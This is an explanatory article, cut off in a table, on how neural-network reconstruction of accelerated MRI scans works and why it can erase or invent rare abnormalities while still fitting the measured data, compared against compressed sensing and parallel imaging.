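# AI reconstruction of accelerated MRI and the risk of missing rare abnormalities

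## How can an MRI scan be made from fewer measurements?

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses a strong magnet and radio waves to make cross-sectional pictures of the inside of the body. It shows soft tissue such as brain, muscle and cartilage in fine detail, and doctors use it to look for problems such as tumours, strokes, inflammation and torn ligaments. But MRI is slow. An examination can easily last more than 30 minutes, and the patient has to lie still for nearly all of it.

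Accelerated MRI shortens a scan by taking fewer measurements than a complete image requires and using software to estimate the rest. Since about 2016, researchers have built this software with neural networks, programs that learn from examples, in this case earlier scans. Manufacturers now sell it, and hospitals use it routinely. Because the network fills in missing information using what it learned from other people's scans, a small or unusual abnormality may fade from the image or be replaced by normal-looking tissue. How serious that risk is depends first on what the shortened scan still measures.

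### Why hospitals want shorter scans

In an overview for radiologists, Lin, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence for MR Image Reconstruction*, name the costs of a long scan. Patients move, which spoils the images. Some cannot tolerate the examination. Each scan also carries a high fixed cost, so fewer people get one. Çukur, Dar and colleagues (2025), in *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction*, give typical lengths for several examinations, together with the lengths they think advanced reconstruction could achieve:

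| Examination | Usual length | Possible length |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, standard protocol | 20–30 min | 5–10 min |
| Abdomen | 30–45 min | 10–15 min |
| Heart | 30–60 min | 10–20 min |
| Whole body | 45–90 min | 15–30 min |

The right-hand column is an estimate of what is feasible, and some of the gain would come from other techniques, such as correcting for breathing.

Governments invest in AI software for MRI mainly to shorten waiting lists. According to the Government of Alberta's *Expanding MRI access through AI innovation* (2026), the software has allowed nearly 12,000 additional scans on ten scanners since April 2025. The province is spending nearly $14 million to extend it to more machines, and expects 20 per cent more MRI capacity, or over 41,000 extra scans a year. The Department of Health and Social Care's *One million more scans to help catch cancer sooner* (2026) gives a larger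 figure for Britain, but that figure combines the effects of AI technology and 125 more scanners.

### Why MRI is slow

An MRI scanner's magnet lines up the magnetism of hydrogen nuclei in the body. A radio pulse tips that magnetism over, and the nuclei then give off a faint radio signal. A receiver coil, which works like an antenna next to the body, picks up the signal from a whole slice of tissue at once. Unlike a camera image, which records the brightness of each point in a scene, this signal doesn't show where each part of it came from.

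To recover the positions, the scanner applies extra magnetic fields that vary in strength across the body, so that nuclei in different places fall out of step by different amounts. Each reading measures how strongly one pattern of stripes, of a given width and direction, is present in the slice. Such a pattern is called a spatial frequency, and the table of all the readings, which is the raw data of the scan, is called *k-space*. The readings for broad stripes are at the centre of k-space and determine the image's overall brightness and contrast, while those for narrow stripes are further out and provide edges and fine detail. A Fourier transform, the standard calculation for converting between a signal and its frequencies, produces the image by adding up all the stripes at their measured strengths.

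The scanner fills k-space line by line. In the basic method it reads one line after each radio pulse, then waits before it pulses again with a slightly different field. The first part of the review *Cardiovascular magnetic resonance physics for clinicians* gives the arithmetic:

acquisition time = repetition time × number of lines

The repetition time is the interval between one pulse and the next. Measuring more points along a line adds almost no scan time, because the scanner samples them all from a single signal as it arrives. Measuring more lines does lengthen the scan, so a faster scan has to skip whole lines.

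*fastMRI* (Zbontar, Knoll and colleagues, 2018) introduced a public collection of raw knee and brain data, also called fastMRI, which researchers now use to train and compare most of their systems. Its knee images measure 320 by 320 pixels, with a repetition time of 2.2 to 3 seconds. At 3 seconds, reading 320 lines one by one would take 16 minutes. The knee protocol reads four lines after each pulse, which cuts this to 4 minutes. A clinical knee examination typically consists of five series of images, so it still takes about 20 minutes.

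### Leaving lines out

*Undersampling* means measuring only part of k-space to shorten the scan. The *acceleration factor* is the number of measurements in a full scan divided by the number the scanner takes. At an acceleration factor of four, or 4×, the scanner reads 80 of the 320 lines and the knee series takes 1 minute. Commercial AI tools usually work at 2× to 4×. Researchers often try 8× or more.

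The choice of which lines to skip affects the image. If the scanner keeps only the centre of k-space, the image loses its narrow stripes and comes out blurred. Skipping lines throughout k-space keeps the resolution but makes parts of the image overlap, as the four-pixel example below shows. In practice, researchers compromise. The fastMRI sampling patterns keep a central block of lines, 8 per cent of the total at 4× and 4 per cent at 8×, and scatter the remainder over the rest of k-space. For a 320-line image at 8×, that means about 13 central lines and 27 others. Zbontar and colleagues scattered the outer lines at random for knees, which suits older reconstruction methods, and spaced them evenly for brains, which is easier to program on existing scanners.

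The team simulated fast scans by deleting lines from complete data, so no patient in the collection actually had a fast scan of this kind. This method is called *retrospective undersampling*. Its advantage is that a complete image of the same slice remains available as a *reference scan*, the fully sampled or standard-length scan used for comparison with the accelerated one.

Some commercial products clean up a quick image that is noisy or coarse instead of filling in missing lines. Lin and colleagues therefore distinguish reconstruction, which starts from the raw data of all the coils, from post-processing, which improves a finished image. A post-processing tool works without the raw data, so it cannot check its result against them.

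For reconstruction, one equation describes the whole situation, and Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction*, start from it as most of the field does:

y = Ax + e

An MRI scan can be modeled as y = Ax + e, where x is the true image as a list of pixel values, y is the list of measurements, and e is noise. The matrix A represents the scanner and applies three operations. It first multiplies the image by the sensitivity of each receiver coil, because a coil picks up nearby tissue more strongly than distant tissue. It then takes the Fourier transform of each result. Finally, it applies the sampling mask, which keeps only the lines that the scanner measures. Reconstruction means finding x from y and A. This is easy with a full set of lines, but with a single coil and missing lines there are fewer equations than unknowns, so infinitely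 many images fit the same data.

### An example with four pixels

For an image of four pixels in a row, scanned with one coil and no noise, k-space amounts to four numbers: the sum of all pixels, the alternating sum (first minus second plus third minus fourth), the difference between pixels 1 and 3, and the difference between pixels 2 and 4. If the scanner skips every other line of k-space, an acceleration of 2×, it records the sum and the alternating sum but misses both differences.

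| Image | Sum | Alternating sum |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5, 5, 5), uniform tissue | 20 | 0 |
| (5, 5, 6, 5), bright spot at pixel 3 | 21 | 1 |
| (6, 5, 5, 5), bright spot at pixel 1 | 21 | 1 |
| (5.5, 5, 5.5, 5), two fainter spots | 21 | 1 |

If the scanner records 21 and 1, the tissue cannot be uniform at 5, and at least one pixel must be brighter. But a spot at pixel 1, a spot at pixel 3, and a half-strength spot at each would all give the same readings, so no calculation can tell them apart from these readings alone.

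Adding the two readings and halving gives 11, the total of pixels 1 and 3. Subtracting them and halving gives 10, the total of pixels 2 and 4. So the scan determines the sum of each pair but not how that sum is divided between the two pixels. Because the pixels in each pair lie half an image apart, the undersampled scan has in effect folded one half of the picture onto the other, which is called *aliasing*. The simplest reconstruction fills in the missing numbers with zeros and transforms back. It produces (5.5, 5, 5.5, 5), which shows the spot at half strength and an equally bright ghost half an image away. In a real scan at 2× with evenly spaced lines, the ghost is a copy of the whole body part.

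### Parallel imaging

Long before neural networks, hospitals dealt with this folding by using several coils at once. If one coil is near pixel 1 and another near pixel 3, each might pick up its own pixel at full strength and the distant one at half strength. With the bright spot at pixel 3, the folded pair gives 5 + 3 = 8 in the coil near pixel 1 and 2.5 + 6 = 8.5 in the coil near pixel 3. With the spot at pixel 1, the two readings are swapped. The readings give two equations, which are enough to solve for the two pixel values. This is called *parallel imaging*. The method in this example, SENSE, unfolds the picture pixel by pixel using maps of the coil sensitivities. The other common method, GRAPPA, works in k-space. It estimates each missing point as a weighted sum of neighbouring points from all the coils, and finds the weights from the centre of k-space, which the scanner has measured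 in full. In both methods, the extra information comes from the patient in the scanner. AI products usually build on parallel imaging, so the same scan often uses both.

Parallel imaging makes the image noisier. Biglands, Radjenovic and Ridgway (2012), in the second part of *Cardiovascular magnetic resonance physics for clinicians*, note that the ratio of signal to noise falls with the square root of the acceleration factor, so it drops by about 30 per cent at 2×. By the same rule, it drops by half at 4×. Overlap between the coils increases the noise further. In the example, an error of 0.1 in one coil's reading shifts the estimate of that coil's own pixel by about 0.13. If the distant pixel came through at 90 per cent strength instead of 50, the same error would shift the estimate by more than 0.5, half the height of the bright spot. The 15 coils of the fastMRI knee scans would in theory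 permit a 15-fold speed-up, but Zbontar and colleagues report that parallel imaging typically achieves a two- to three-fold speed-up in the clinic.

### What the measurements miss

Image content that leaves no trace in the measurements makes up the *null space* of the scan. In the single-coil example the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) belongs to it, since both its sum and its alternating sum are zero. One can add any multiple of this pattern to an image and the readings stay the same. The same holds for (0, 1, 0, −1). Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, describe such content as "invisible" to the imaging system, and they split every image into a part that the scanner measured and a part that lies in the null space. For the spot at pixel 3 the split is

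(5, 5, 6, 5) = (5.5, 5, 5.5, 5) + (−0.5, 0, 0.5, 0)

The first term on the right is the ghosted image from before. Only the second term places the spot at pixel 3, and the scan contains no information about that term.

With many coils, the strict null space shrinks and may disappear, but some image content can still leave too weak a trace to recover stably from noisy data. Bhadra and colleagues therefore use a wider notion, the generalised null space, which also includes this content. For the two coils with 90 per cent overlap, the readings determine both pixels in principle, but a modest error in the readings obscures the true pixel values. As the acceleration factor rises, more of the image falls into the generalised null space.

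Something other than the measurements has to settle what goes there. That something is the *prior*: what a reconstruction method assumes, or has learned, about how images usually look. Heckel and colleagues give the standard form, in which the software looks for the image x that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖Ax − y‖² + λR(x)

The term on the left measures *data consistency*, the agreement between the reconstructed image and the measurements the scanner took. R(x) is the prior, which is larger for images that look wrong. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms.

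In the four-pixel example, the three candidate images fit the data equally well, so the choice between them depends entirely on the prior. A prior that favours the most even image leads to the one with two fainter spots. A prior that favours as few unusual pixels as possible, which is roughly the idea behind compressed sensing, rules out that image but leaves a tie between a spot at pixel 1 and a spot at pixel 3. A neural network trained on patients whose bright spots were nearly always at pixel 1 will probably return (6, 5, 5, 5). For most patients that is correct, and better than the ghosted image. For a patient with a spot at pixel 3, the image is wrong at pixels 1 and 3 but still looks ordinary.

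### Hallucination, and how it differs from other faults

An error of this kind is a *hallucination*, a realistic but false feature of a reconstruction. It can be an *erasure*, in which a real structure disappears or normal-looking tissue replaces it, as at pixel 3, or an *invention*, in which a structure appears that the patient does not have, as at pixel 1. One mistake can produce both, as it does in this example. Kc, Zeng and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) call these subtractive and additive hallucinations in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026).

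Researchers do not agree on exactly what counts as a hallucination. Bhadra and colleagues define it by its cause, as a false structure that comes from the prior and that the measurements could not have produced. Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations in medical devices*, also from the FDA, define it by its effect on the viewer, as an error plausible enough to pass for the truth. They accept that this makes the threshold depend on who is looking and for what purpose, since an error that fools a novice may be obvious to a specialist. They also distinguish impactful hallucinations from benign ones, which make no significant difference to the task. For rare abnormalities, plausibility seems the more useful test, because the errors that endanger a patient are the ones the radiologist does not notice. The cause still matters for prevention. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026),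 in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, prove that when a method returns realistic images that fit the data, it can add a false detail only if that detail is almost invisible in the measurements. They conclude that hallucinations can arise simply because the data are incomplete, whatever the design of the network.

The older faults of MRI are of another kind. Noise is a grain over the picture. Blur softens edges. A patient who moves leaves ghosts and smears, and badly unfolded data leave overlapping copies of the anatomy. All of these can hide a lesion, and a lesion that noise has drowned is just as thoroughly missed as one that a network has erased. But a radiologist can usually see that the image is poor, and can repeat the series or report that the examination was inconclusive. Granstedt and colleagues give the case of a smoothing filter: if the radiologist thinks it has smoothed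 a lesion too much, the radiologist can switch it off. An erasure offers no such cue, since the tissue in its place is as sharp and clean as the tissue around it. (Over-smoothing by a neural network lies somewhere in between, and different authors would classify it differently.)

Kc and colleagues illustrate the problem with an image from computed tomography (CT), an X-ray technique. A neural network enlarged a coarse CT image fourfold. In the result, a single continuous loop of bowel appeared as two separate loops, with a plaque-like structure nearby that did not exist. Both errors looked like anatomy and became apparent only in a careful comparison with the original image at normal resolution. A patient who has an accelerated scan in hospital usually has no such image for comparison, because the accelerated scan is done in place of the full one.

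## How does neural reconstruction differ from compressed sensing?

Compressed sensing and neural reconstruction both combine the measurements with a prior. Compressed sensing applies the same fixed mathematical measure of simplicity to every patient, while neural reconstruction gets its prior from a network fitted to earlier scans. The methods still overlap, because one of the most successful kinds of network is a compressed-sensing algorithm with a single step replaced.

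### Sparse images

Compressed sensing relies on medical images being compressible, as photographs are. The JPEG 2000 file format, for instance, uses a *wavelet transform*, which rewrites a picture as a list of coefficients, each giving the contrast at one place and one scale. Most of the coefficients are close to zero, so dropping them barely changes the picture. An image with few large coefficients is called *sparse*. *Compressed Sensing MRI* (Lustig, Donoho and colleagues, 2008) reports that the largest 10 per cent of wavelet coefficients captured the important information in a typical brain image. For a slice of an angiogram, an image of blood vessels, the largest 5 per cent of the differences between neighbouring pixels were enough. These differences make up the image's *gradient*. The sum of their sizes is its *total variation*, which is low for a picture made of flat patches.

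The reconstruction software looks for the image x that minimises

‖Ax − y‖² + λ‖Ψx‖₁

This is the general reconstruction formula with the prior R(x) filled in. Ψ is the chosen transform, and ‖Ψx‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Minimising this sum favours images with few non-zero coefficients, and a computer can do it efficiently. Counting the non-zero coefficients would measure sparsity more directly, but minimising the count would mean trying an impractically large number of combinations.

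### Random gaps

Sparsity helps only if the artifacts from the missing lines look like noise, a property called *incoherence*. Regular gaps produce shifted copies of the anatomy, each as sparse as the original, so the software cannot use sparsity to identify the true one. Lustig and colleagues call recovery in that case "hopeless". When the gaps are random, energy from each structure spreads thinly over the whole image and looks like noise. Noise is not sparse, so the software can separate it from the anatomy.

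A scanner cannot jump at random between single points of k-space, because it reads whole lines. Donoho, Pauly and Lustig avoided this limit in *Rapid MR Imaging with "Compressed Sensing" and Randomly Under-Sampled 3DFT Trajectories* (2006) by using three-dimensional scans, in which the lines lie side by side in two directions and the scanner can sample them at random without losing time. They demonstrated angiography at 5× acceleration. Lustig, Donoho and Pauly then described the method for MRI more generally in *Sparse MRI* (2007). In ordinary two-dimensional slices, the sampling can be random in only one direction, which makes the artefacts less like noise.

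### How the software finds the image

Çukur and colleagues give a standard solver, which repeats a data step and a sparsity step:

v = x − αAᵀ(Ax − y)

new x = ΨᵀS(Ψv)

The data step calculates the measurements the current image x would have produced and compares them with the real ones. Aᵀ converts the discrepancy back into an image, and the software subtracts α times this image from x. The sparsity step converts the result v into coefficients and applies *soft thresholding*, S, which moves every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount and sets any smaller in magnitude than that amount to zero. The software then converts the coefficients back into an image.

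A four-pixel example shows the process. Suppose the true image is one bright vessel on a dark background, (0, 0, 1, 0), and the scanner records everything except the alternating sum. The image is already sparse, so no transform is needed. The solver starts from a blank image, uses a threshold of 0.1, and proceeds as follows.

| Round | After the data step | After the sparsity step |
|---|---|---|
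| 1 | (−0.25, 0.25, 0.75, 0.25) | (−0.15, 0.15, 0.65, 0.15) |
| 2 | (−0.20, 0.20, 0.80, 0.20) | (−0.10, 0.10, 0.70, 0.10) |
| 3 | (−0.15, 0.15, 0.85, 0.15) | (−0.05, 0.05, 0.75, 0.05) |
| 4 | (−0.10, 0.10, 0.90, 0.10) | (0, 0, 0.80, 0) |
| 5 | (−0.05, 0.05, 0.95, 0.05) | (0, 0, 0.85, 0) |

The first data step produces the zero-filled image, in which the vessel has three-quarters of its true brightness and interference covers the other pixels. By the fourth round, the interference is gone. The vessel settles at about 0.87 of its true brightness because the threshold keeps reducing it. A lower threshold would bring the vessel closer to its true brightness but let more noise through.

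A vessel of brightness 0.1 appears at 0.075 after the first data step, which is below the threshold, so the result is a blank image. Compressed sensing can therefore erase a real structure too. Lustig and colleagues describe a version of the solver that reduces the problem. It detects the strongest components, calculates the interference they cause, subtracts it, and then looks for weaker components with a lower threshold. How low the threshold can go depends on the noise in the scan.

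### What the theorems guarantee

Compressed sensing provably finds the true image under certain conditions. Candes, Romberg and Tao (2004) began *Robust Uncertainty Principles* with an experiment on a standard test picture, a simplified head made of uniform ellipses. They kept its k-space values along only 22 lines through the centre. Filling the gaps with zeros gave severe artefacts, but of all the images that matched the data, the one with the lowest total variation was identical to the original.

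Their main theorem deals with a signal of N values, of which only K are non-zero. The measurements are about n frequencies, chosen at random. If

K ≤ α · n / log N

then the signal that matches the data and has the smallest sum of absolute values is the true one, with probability at least 1 − O(N⁻ᴹ). The number M sets how small the risk of failure must be, and α is roughly 1/(29.6(M + 1)). The same holds for images.

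The proven limit is very conservative. For a 320 by 320 pixel image with a quarter of its k-space measured, and M = 1, the limit is fewer than 40 non-zero pixels. In numerical tests on shorter signals, Candes and colleagues recovered the signal more than 90 per cent of the time when the number of non-zero values was an eighth of the number of measurements. If that ratio carried over, the limit for this image would be 3,200 non-zero pixels.

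The theorem assumes exact zeros, random single frequencies and no noise, and a hospital scan satisfies none of these conditions. Random choice matters a great deal because, as Candes and colleagues point out, a row of evenly spaced spikes has a transform that is also a row of evenly spaced spikes. If a signal of 10,000 values contains 100 such spikes, a scanner that misses 100 particular frequencies records no trace of it, even though it measures the other 9,900. *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements* (2005), by the same three authors, addresses noisy data. According to *MRI at low field* (2024), however, compressed sensing becomes impractical once random noise exceeds the artefacts from the missing lines.

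In *Compressed Sensing* (2006), Donoho dropped the requirement that most of an image's coefficients be exactly zero. If K coefficients describe an image of m pixels well, about K log m measurements are enough to reconstruct it almost as accurately as the K largest coefficients would. Donoho's measurements are random mixtures of the whole image, which MRI only approximates. The guarantee also limits the total error over the image, not the error at any one place. A small, low-contrast lesion produces small coefficients, and if these fall outside the K largest, the lesion can disappear even when the guarantee holds.

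### Networks that clean up an aliased image

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, software adjusts the weights until the network's output is as close as possible, on average over many example scans, to the matching reference scans. The *training loss* measures the remaining difference. In the simplest form of neural reconstruction, the software fills the missing lines with zeros, transforms the result into an aliased image Aᵀy, and passes this through a network G. The training loss is

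Σ ℓ(G(Aᵀy), x)

summed over the training scans, where x is the reference image and ℓ is usually the squared or absolute difference between pixels.

G is often a *U-Net*, a network that repeatedly applies convolution, which replaces each pixel with weighted sums of its neighbourhood. As it does this, it shrinks the image so that distant parts can influence one another, then enlarges it to full size. Shortcut connections carry fine detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. Heckel and colleagues consider the U-Net a very good compromise between image quality and the amount of computation required.

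A plain U-Net produces the image in a single fast pass, with no data-consistency step to check it against the measurements. Its prior consists of the weights, so there is no separate formula R(x) to inspect. AUTOMAP, an early system, relied even more heavily on training. It used examples to learn the whole conversion from k-space to image, although the Fourier transform is known exactly.

### Unrolled networks

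An unrolled network puts the measurements back into the process. Its designers take an iterative solver like the one for compressed sensing, fix the number of rounds in advance, and replace the sparsity step with a small network. The best-known example is the variational network of Hammernik and colleagues. Heckel and colleagues write one of its rounds as

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηₜAᵀ(Axₜ − y) + CNNₜ(xₜ)

The middle term is the data step from compressed sensing, with a step size ηₜ. The last term is a correction from a convolutional network. In compressed sensing with a total variation prior, the prior's part of the update is a convolution with fixed filters. Hammernik and colleagues developed the network design directly from this method by learning the filters during training. Later versions use a full U-Net for the correction.

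The four-pixel example with the bright spot shows how the terms interact. The readings were a sum of 21 and an alternating sum of 1, and the zero-filled image was (5.5, 5, 5.5, 5). This image already fits the readings, so the first data step changes nothing. If the learned correction then adds 0.5 to pixel 1, the sum rises to 21.5, which is too high, and the next data step takes 0.25 off each of pixels 1 and 3. The result, (5.75, 5, 5.25, 5), fits the readings again. The data step has restored the total of pixels 1 and 3, but the learned correction has moved part of the spot from pixel 3 to pixel 1.

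Training compares only the last image with the reference scan, so it adjusts the corrections and step sizes of all rounds together. The learned corrections serve as the prior. Since each round adds a correction alongside the data step, the final image need not fit the data exactly. Çukur and colleagues describe a stricter design, in which every round ends with the image that best balances the measurements against the network's output. A related approach, *plug-and-play*, takes a network trained separately to remove noise and inserts it into an ordinary solver.

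Unrolled networks are among the most accurate reconstruction methods by the usual scores. Heckel and colleagues note that in the 2020 fastMRI challenge, a public competition, all the top methods were networks trained end to end, from the measurements to the finished image.

### Adversarial networks

Networks trained on pixel differences tend to produce smooth images, and adversarial training is a way to make them look more realistic. It uses a pair of networks. The generator G produces images, and the discriminator D receives both generated images and real reference images and outputs a probability that each is real. The loss is the average of

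log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z)))

where x is a real image and z is the generator's input. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this value and the generator to lower it, until generated images are hard to tell from real ones.

Researchers use generative adversarial networks for MRI reconstruction in two ways. In the first, the generator's input z is the aliased image, and the training loss combines the adversarial term with a measure of how far the output is from the reference scan. The output may disagree with the measurements, as Heckel and colleagues point out, so some designs add a layer that projects the image back onto the set of images that fit the data. In the second, the generator learns to turn random numbers into realistic MR images without reference to a particular scan. To reconstruct a patient's image, the software searches for numbers z such that AG(z), the measurements predicted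 from the generated image, matches the actual measurements y. Only this search enforces consistency with the data, and the prior is the range of images that the generator can produce.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model also learns what MR images look like independently of the scan. During training, software adds random noise ε to a complete image x, at a strength that depends on a step number t, and the network G estimates the noise. The loss is the average of

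‖ε − G(√ᾱₜ x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε, t)‖²

The factor ᾱₜ falls from near 1 to near 0 as t rises, so the network trains on everything from slightly noisy images to pure noise. Neither A nor y appears in this loss. The prior approximates the whole distribution of images in the training set.

Reconstruction starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. In the version that Çukur and colleagues give, each step produces a slightly cleaner image x̃ and then corrects it:

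xₜ₋₁ = x̃ + Aᵀ(y − Ax̃)

With a single coil, this correction restores the measured k-space values and keeps the model's estimates for the rest. Only this step depends on how the scanner sampled the data, so the same model can be used with different sampling patterns without retraining. Different random starts produce different images that fit the same data, and the variation among them gives some indication of uncertainty. The method is slow because the network has to run many times for each image.

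### The effect of the training loss on a rare finding

Even when a network is as good as its training allows, the choice of loss function affects how it reconstructs an unusual abnormality. Suppose that among training patients with the four-pixel readings of 21 and 1, nine in ten had the bright spot at pixel 1 and one in ten at pixel 3. A new patient with the same readings has it at pixel 3. The ideal output for each loss can be worked out by hand.

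| Training method | Output | The spot at pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared difference | (5.9, 5, 5.1, 5) | keeps a tenth of its height |
| Absolute difference | (6, 5, 5, 5) | disappears |
| Adversarial term plus pixel difference | usually (6, 5, 5, 5) | usually disappears |
| Diffusion model, one sample | (6, 5, 5, 5) nine times in ten, (5, 5, 6, 5) one time in ten | usually disappears |

A network trained to minimise the average squared difference from the true image learns to output the mean of the possible images, and one trained on the absolute difference learns the median of each pixel. Adding an adversarial term penalises blends of the possible images, because no real patient looks like that, and the pixel difference then favours the more common possibility. A diffusion model produces each possibility in its true proportion, but a radiologist who receives a single sample will usually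 see the common one.

Every output in the table fits the readings exactly, so a data-consistency step would change nothing. A larger network would not help either, because each output is already the best possible for its loss. If only one training patient in a thousand had the spot at pixel 3, the first method would show it at a thousandth of its height. In compressed sensing, by contrast, the frequency of a finding has no effect. The objective has the same value for a spot at pixel 1 as for one at pixel 3 if its sparsity term adds up departures from the background.

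### Raw data or finished images

Some commercial tools reconstruct images from raw data, while others post-process finished images. Reconstruction tools usually run inside the scanner and come from its manufacturer, often only for newer machines. Independent companies can sell post-processing tools for almost any scanner, and hospitals use these tools to keep old machines in service longer.

A tool's access to the raw data matters for safety, regardless of whether its network operates on images or k-space. Many unrolled networks apply their corrections to images but convert the image back to k-space in every round to compare it with the measurements. Çukur and colleagues also describe networks that process k-space values directly, and hybrids that do both.

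A post-processing tool learns from pairs of fast and slow scans, typically by minimizing the pixel difference between its output and the slow scan. If it removes a faint lesion as noise, no data-consistency step will restore it. However, the hospital can keep the unprocessed image and show it to the radiologist next to the processed one. Tools inside the scanner often deliver only the final image.

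Manufacturers publish little about how their networks are designed, so outsiders can rarely tell which training loss or data step a product uses. Çukur and colleagues describe networks without a data step as commercially deployed. They describe networks with one as mainly in clinical validation, though some products have been approved, and generative methods such as diffusion models as mainly basic research. Patients are therefore currently least likely to encounter generative methods, which produce the most lifelike images.

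### Guarantees and training data

A trained network has no equivalent of the recovery theorems. Training gives a low average error on scans that resemble the training set, but that average can be low even if the network gets one rare finding wrong every time. Heckel and colleagues describe unrolled designs with mathematical guarantees, but these concern whether the rounds settle on a stable result and how much small disturbances change it. A network can satisfy both guarantees and still reconstruct the anatomy incorrectly.

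The difference between the two methods is smaller in hospital practice, because real scans violate the assumptions of compressed sensing's theorems. Compressed sensing still has an explicit prior, so a physicist can calculate ‖Ψx‖₁ for an image with and without a lesion and see how much the lesion adds. The only way to find out how a network handles the lesion is to test it on a scan that contains one.

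Networks also need suitable training data, and most methods require complete scans as references, which are slow and expensive to collect. Self-supervised training avoids this by splitting the lines of an already shortened scan into two groups and training the network to predict one from the other, but the network still learns from other patients. Scan-specific networks avoid the influence of other people's anatomy because the software fits each network from scratch to one patient's measurements. This is slow, however, and Heckel and colleagues report that the images are usually worse than those from networks trained on other patients' scans.

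### How the failures look

Çukur and colleagues reconstructed the same brain slice with several methods, which produced different kinds of errors. Parallel imaging alone left noise and aliasing. Adding compressed sensing reduced the noise but produced block-like artefacts, which are typical of a prior that favours simple patches. A network trained on other patients removed artefacts best and came closer to the reference scan than the classical methods, but it added "a few subtle synthetic features". A scan-specific network was more faithful but left more artefacts. This single slice is only an illustration, but the results agree with how the methods work.

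They conclude more generally that methods with a hand-made prior tend to lose detail visibly, through smoothing or weakened signal in fine structures, and that the operator can reduce the loss by lowering λ and accepting more artefacts. Methods trained on a population also risk inventing features that are common among the training patients but absent in the patient being scanned, and they can erase real features while leaving the image sharp.

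Neural reconstruction and compressed sensing share some weaknesses. A network trained on squared differences blurs the image wherever the correct values are uncertain, just as compressed sensing does, and Çukur and colleagues list limited structural detail as a weakness of networks with a data step. They credit generative methods with excellent detail but list hallucination as a drawback, so a sharper image is not evidence of a more accurate one. It is also unsettled which approach is less stable. Heckel and colleagues find no conclusive evidence that networks are more sensitive than sparsity-based methods to worst-case disturbances.

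### Has radiology been through this before?

Some radiologists answer these worries by pointing to compressed sensing, which also raised fears of strange artefacts when it was new but is now routine. Like neural reconstruction, it leaves out most of the measurements and calculates the rest. Ye (2019), in *Compressed sensing MRI*, took the FDA's approval of commercial products as a sign that the technology was mature.

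Sartoretti, Reischauer and colleagues (2018), in *Common artefacts encountered on images acquired with combined compressed sensing and SENSE*, described the routine use of compressed sensing at a Swiss hospital. Over four months, the hospital used a Philips product in 850 brain, 169 knee and 263 spine examinations, and it shortened most series by 25 to 50 per cent. Two radiologists found artefacts that did not occur without compressed sensing, and gave them names such as "wax-layer" and "starry-sky". These artefacts appeared in 27 per cent of the scans of one common brain series and 2 per cent of another. The team wrote that such artefacts are unpredictable and often hard to recognise, but that in their experience they disturbed the images only slightly and did not affect how radiologists read them.

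This supports part of the argument, namely that radiologists can learn the typical faults of a new method and that a method with faults can still be useful. It also weakens the claim that the errors of compressed sensing are always obvious. But routine use of compressed sensing is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears, because Sartoretti and colleagues counted artefacts and did not check whether any lesions had gone missing. The hospital had also chosen its settings by scanning 20 young, healthy volunteers and picking the fastest version that looked the same as the usual images, which cannot show whether a faint lesion would remain visible.

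What compressed sensing loses depends mainly on how large and bright a structure is, so a hospital can scan a test object with small, faint spots and get a rough idea of what will disappear in patients. What a neural network loses also depends on what its training patients had. A network can reconstruct two lesions of the same size and contrast differently because one is common and the other is not, and a test object with standard spots will not reveal this. Experience with compressed sensing therefore cannot show that a network will preserve rare abnormalities. The stronger argument for today's products is their modest acceleration, which leaves the network less to fill in.

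## Why can an abnormality vanish from an image that fits the measurements?

An accelerated scan measures only part of the image, and the reconstruction fills in the rest using its prior. If a lesion is lost only from the unmeasured part, the reconstruction still fits the data perfectly. But most lesions leave some trace in the measurements, so the risk depends on how strong that trace is and how unlikely the lesion is under the prior.

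### The part of the image that the scan did not measure

Every image x is the sum of a measured part and a null-space part:

x = A⁺Ax + (I − A⁺A)x

The matrix A represents the scanner. Its *pseudoinverse*, A⁺, converts measurements into the smallest image that fits them, which for a single coil is the zero-filled image. The matrix I leaves an image unchanged, so the second term is what remains of x after subtracting the measured part. For the four-pixel image with a bright spot at pixel 3, the first term is the ghosted image and the second is the correction that places the spot.

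The usual check on a reconstruction x̂ is its *residual*, ‖Ax̂ − y‖, the total mismatch between the measurements that x̂ predicts and the real ones. Adding a null-space image n to x̂ makes no difference to it, because An = 0:

‖A(x̂ + n) − y‖ = ‖Ax̂ + An − y‖ = ‖Ax̂ − y‖

If a network deletes the null-space part of a lesion, the residual doesn't change, because the measurements don't capture that part. In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, a review of 263 studies, Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) describe such content as "invisible to any measurement-space consistency check".

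The null space can be very large. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a 256 by 256 image at 4× acceleration. There are 65,536 pixels but only 16,384 measurements, so the null space has 49,152 dimensions.

*On Ambiguity in Linear Inverse Problems* (Haldar, 2022) also shows how to work out what the data determine about one feature of the image. Let w be a list of weights, one per pixel, so that wᵀx is a quantity of interest, such as the brightness of one pixel or the difference between two. If adding a null-space image never changes wᵀx, then across all images that fit the measurements to within a tolerance ε, wᵀx lies in a finite interval, and Haldar gives a formula for its ends. Otherwise, wᵀx can take any value. In the four-pixel example, the difference between pixels 1 and 3 can take any value, so only a prior can exclude absurd ones.

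### Most lesions leave a trace

The same example shows why it is difficult to erase a lesion completely. Software can move the spot or split it in two without contradicting the data, but it cannot delete the spot, because uniform tissue would not produce the readings that the scanner recorded. More generally, if d is the difference that a lesion makes to the image, erasing the lesion changes the predicted measurements by Ad.

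The table gives the calculated size of this trace for a lesion of uniform brightness in a 320-line image, scanned with one coil and the random fastMRI sampling pattern. Size here means the average share of the lesion's energy (the sum of its squared pixel values) that falls on measured lines.

| Width of lesion | Measured at 4× | Measured at 8× |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 25% | 13% |
| 4 pixels | 44% | 24% |
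| 16 pixels | 89% | 62% |
| 32 pixels | 93% | 87% |

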